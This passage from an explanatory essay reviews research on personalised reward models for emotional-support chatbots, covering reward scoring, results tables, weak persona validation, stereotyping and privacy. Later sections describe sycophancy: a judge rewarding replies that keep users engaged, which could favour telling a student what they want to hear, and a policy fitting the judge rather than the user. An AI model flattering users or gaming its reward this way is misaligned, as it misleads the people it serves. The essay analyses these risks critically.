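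If a reply scores 0.8 for understanding, 0.5 for expression and 0.8 for reception, the harmonic mean is 0.67. A bystander score of 0.8 then subtracts 0.1, leaving 0.57. The reply might score low for expression because it is gentle and exploratory, while the person's memories suggest they want practical steps.

GRPO uses these rewards to train the policy. Because the judge may write different criteria each time, the researchers also tried averaging eight evaluations of each reply. For a group of eight replies, this takes 192 judge calls for the three personal scores alone.

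The table shows average scores out of 5 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, tested on users with a personality type absent from training.

| Training | Qwen3 judge | DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 2.82 |
| PERM, with the same rubric for every user | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| PereGRM, one evaluation per reply | 4.34 | 3.32 |
| PereGRM, eight evaluations per reply | 4.44 | 3.38 |

With eight evaluations, PereGRM beat PERM by 0.40 when scored by the judge used to train it, but by only 0.16 when scored by the other judge. Both judges also scored the test replies against criteria written for each user, which favours a policy trained on such criteria. The researchers report that PereGRM also beat a version with fixed, human-written criteria.

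In another test, the researchers took away the memories, and the trained policy's score fell only from 4.34 to 4.20, still far above the untrained model's 3.64. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better support in general, or from a better fit to the judge, rather than from knowing the user. When they gave the policy another user's memories, its score fell to 3.47, below the untrained model's. The policy does adapt to the memories it is given, so the wrong ones make its replies worse.

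### Who checked the inferred preferences

Zheng and colleagues do not report asking WildChat users to check their own personas. Three trained annotators reviewed 30 examples and judged the persona reasonable about 94% of the time, but they were checking whether it followed from the memories, not whether it was true. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a story or a school essay may leave memories that look like facts about their own life.

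Even accurate memories can support different conclusions. In one example, a user complains that someone has dismissed their restaurant experience. The researchers take the user's emphasis on past achievements as a sign of strong self-esteem, but a person who doubted their own worth might write the same thing.

The annotators also scored 30 replies on the same criteria as the judges. The average correlation between annotators was only 0.12, so they barely agreed with each other. The judges' scores correlated with the human ones at 0.38 and 0.49, which the researchers call reasonable agreement. With so few replies and so little agreement among annotators, this is weak evidence that the judges' scores reflect what a particular user would want.

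Echo-N1 did slightly better, because the annotators who had labelled the conversations reviewed the preferences Gemini inferred. A stronger test would recruit users who agree to share their history and let them correct their own personas. They would then choose between personalised and ordinary replies to their own messages, without knowing which was which. If they did not prefer the personalised replies, the gains in the table would reflect the judges' assumptions about these users.

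### Personal choice within common limits

The case for personalisation is that a single tone already favours some people. A policy that answers everyone alike can't satisfy both a grieving user who wants their faith affirmed and one who wants a secular reply. Zheng and colleagues also found that general empathy training helped users less if a language model had rated them low in openness, a personality trait linked to interest in new ideas and experiences.

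The same methods can stereotype people. A persona turns a few facts about a person into a general description, and the policy then treats them as if it fits. Group labels carry a greater risk. For example, Demir and colleagues found unsourced claims about Black savers in a policy's advice. An assistant could ask users which tone they want instead of guessing it from their identity.

Personalisation also needs information that people may not want a company to keep. The memories most useful for emotional support are likely to concern illness, family conflict or loneliness. Shayegani and colleagues suggest giving those who train the scoring model only embeddings of conversations, so that nobody has to read the text. This reduces exposure, but embeddings can still contain personal information, and the service has to process the original messages.

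The third danger is that users get the agreement they want. PereGRM instructs the judge to assess whether a reply would make this user "genuinely eager to continue the conversation". For a student who wants permission to quit, reply A might meet that test best. A memory that the student dislikes criticism would make the problem worse, because the judge could treat agreement as sensitivity to the student's personality. As in PERM, the bystander penalty can't block such a reply.

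Kirk and colleagues ask whether there should be limits on which preferences count as legitimate. They point out that people may want things that harm them, such as a very humanlike chatbot, or things that conflict with other people's interests. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised both to limit sycophancy for everyone and to give users more personal choice.

A reward can combine the two by checking accuracy and safety first, using the same standard for every user, and then applying personal preferences only to replies that pass. For the student, reply A would fail because it endorses a large decision without mentioning the alternatives. Replies B and C would pass, so the system could reward B for a student who wants comfort and C for one who prefers plain advice. The judge that checks accuracy and safety should not see the persona, or it might pass reply A as what this student needs.

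Someone still has to set the limits, and experts disagree about those too. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues could not agree on how clearly an assistant should state that it is an AI. A fixed rule would impose one clinical view on everyone, but a personal setting would let some users turn off what other clinicians consider a safeguard. Publishing the rules and the disagreements behind them would at least let users and clinicians object. Kirk and colleagues similarly recommend being open about individual disagreements before combining people's preferences.

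Within the limits, letting users choose a tone avoids much of the guesswork and needs no stored history. But people don't always know in advance what they will like. In PRISM, the preferences participants stated before their conversations correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. The researchers caution that the task's design could explain part of this. A warmth setting should therefore be easy to change, and a request during a conversation should override it.

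A team can test whether personal choice stays within the limits by sending the same message under different tone settings and personas. The replies to the student may vary in warmth and directness, but the resit rules, the withdrawal deadline and the advice to check both before quitting should stay the same.
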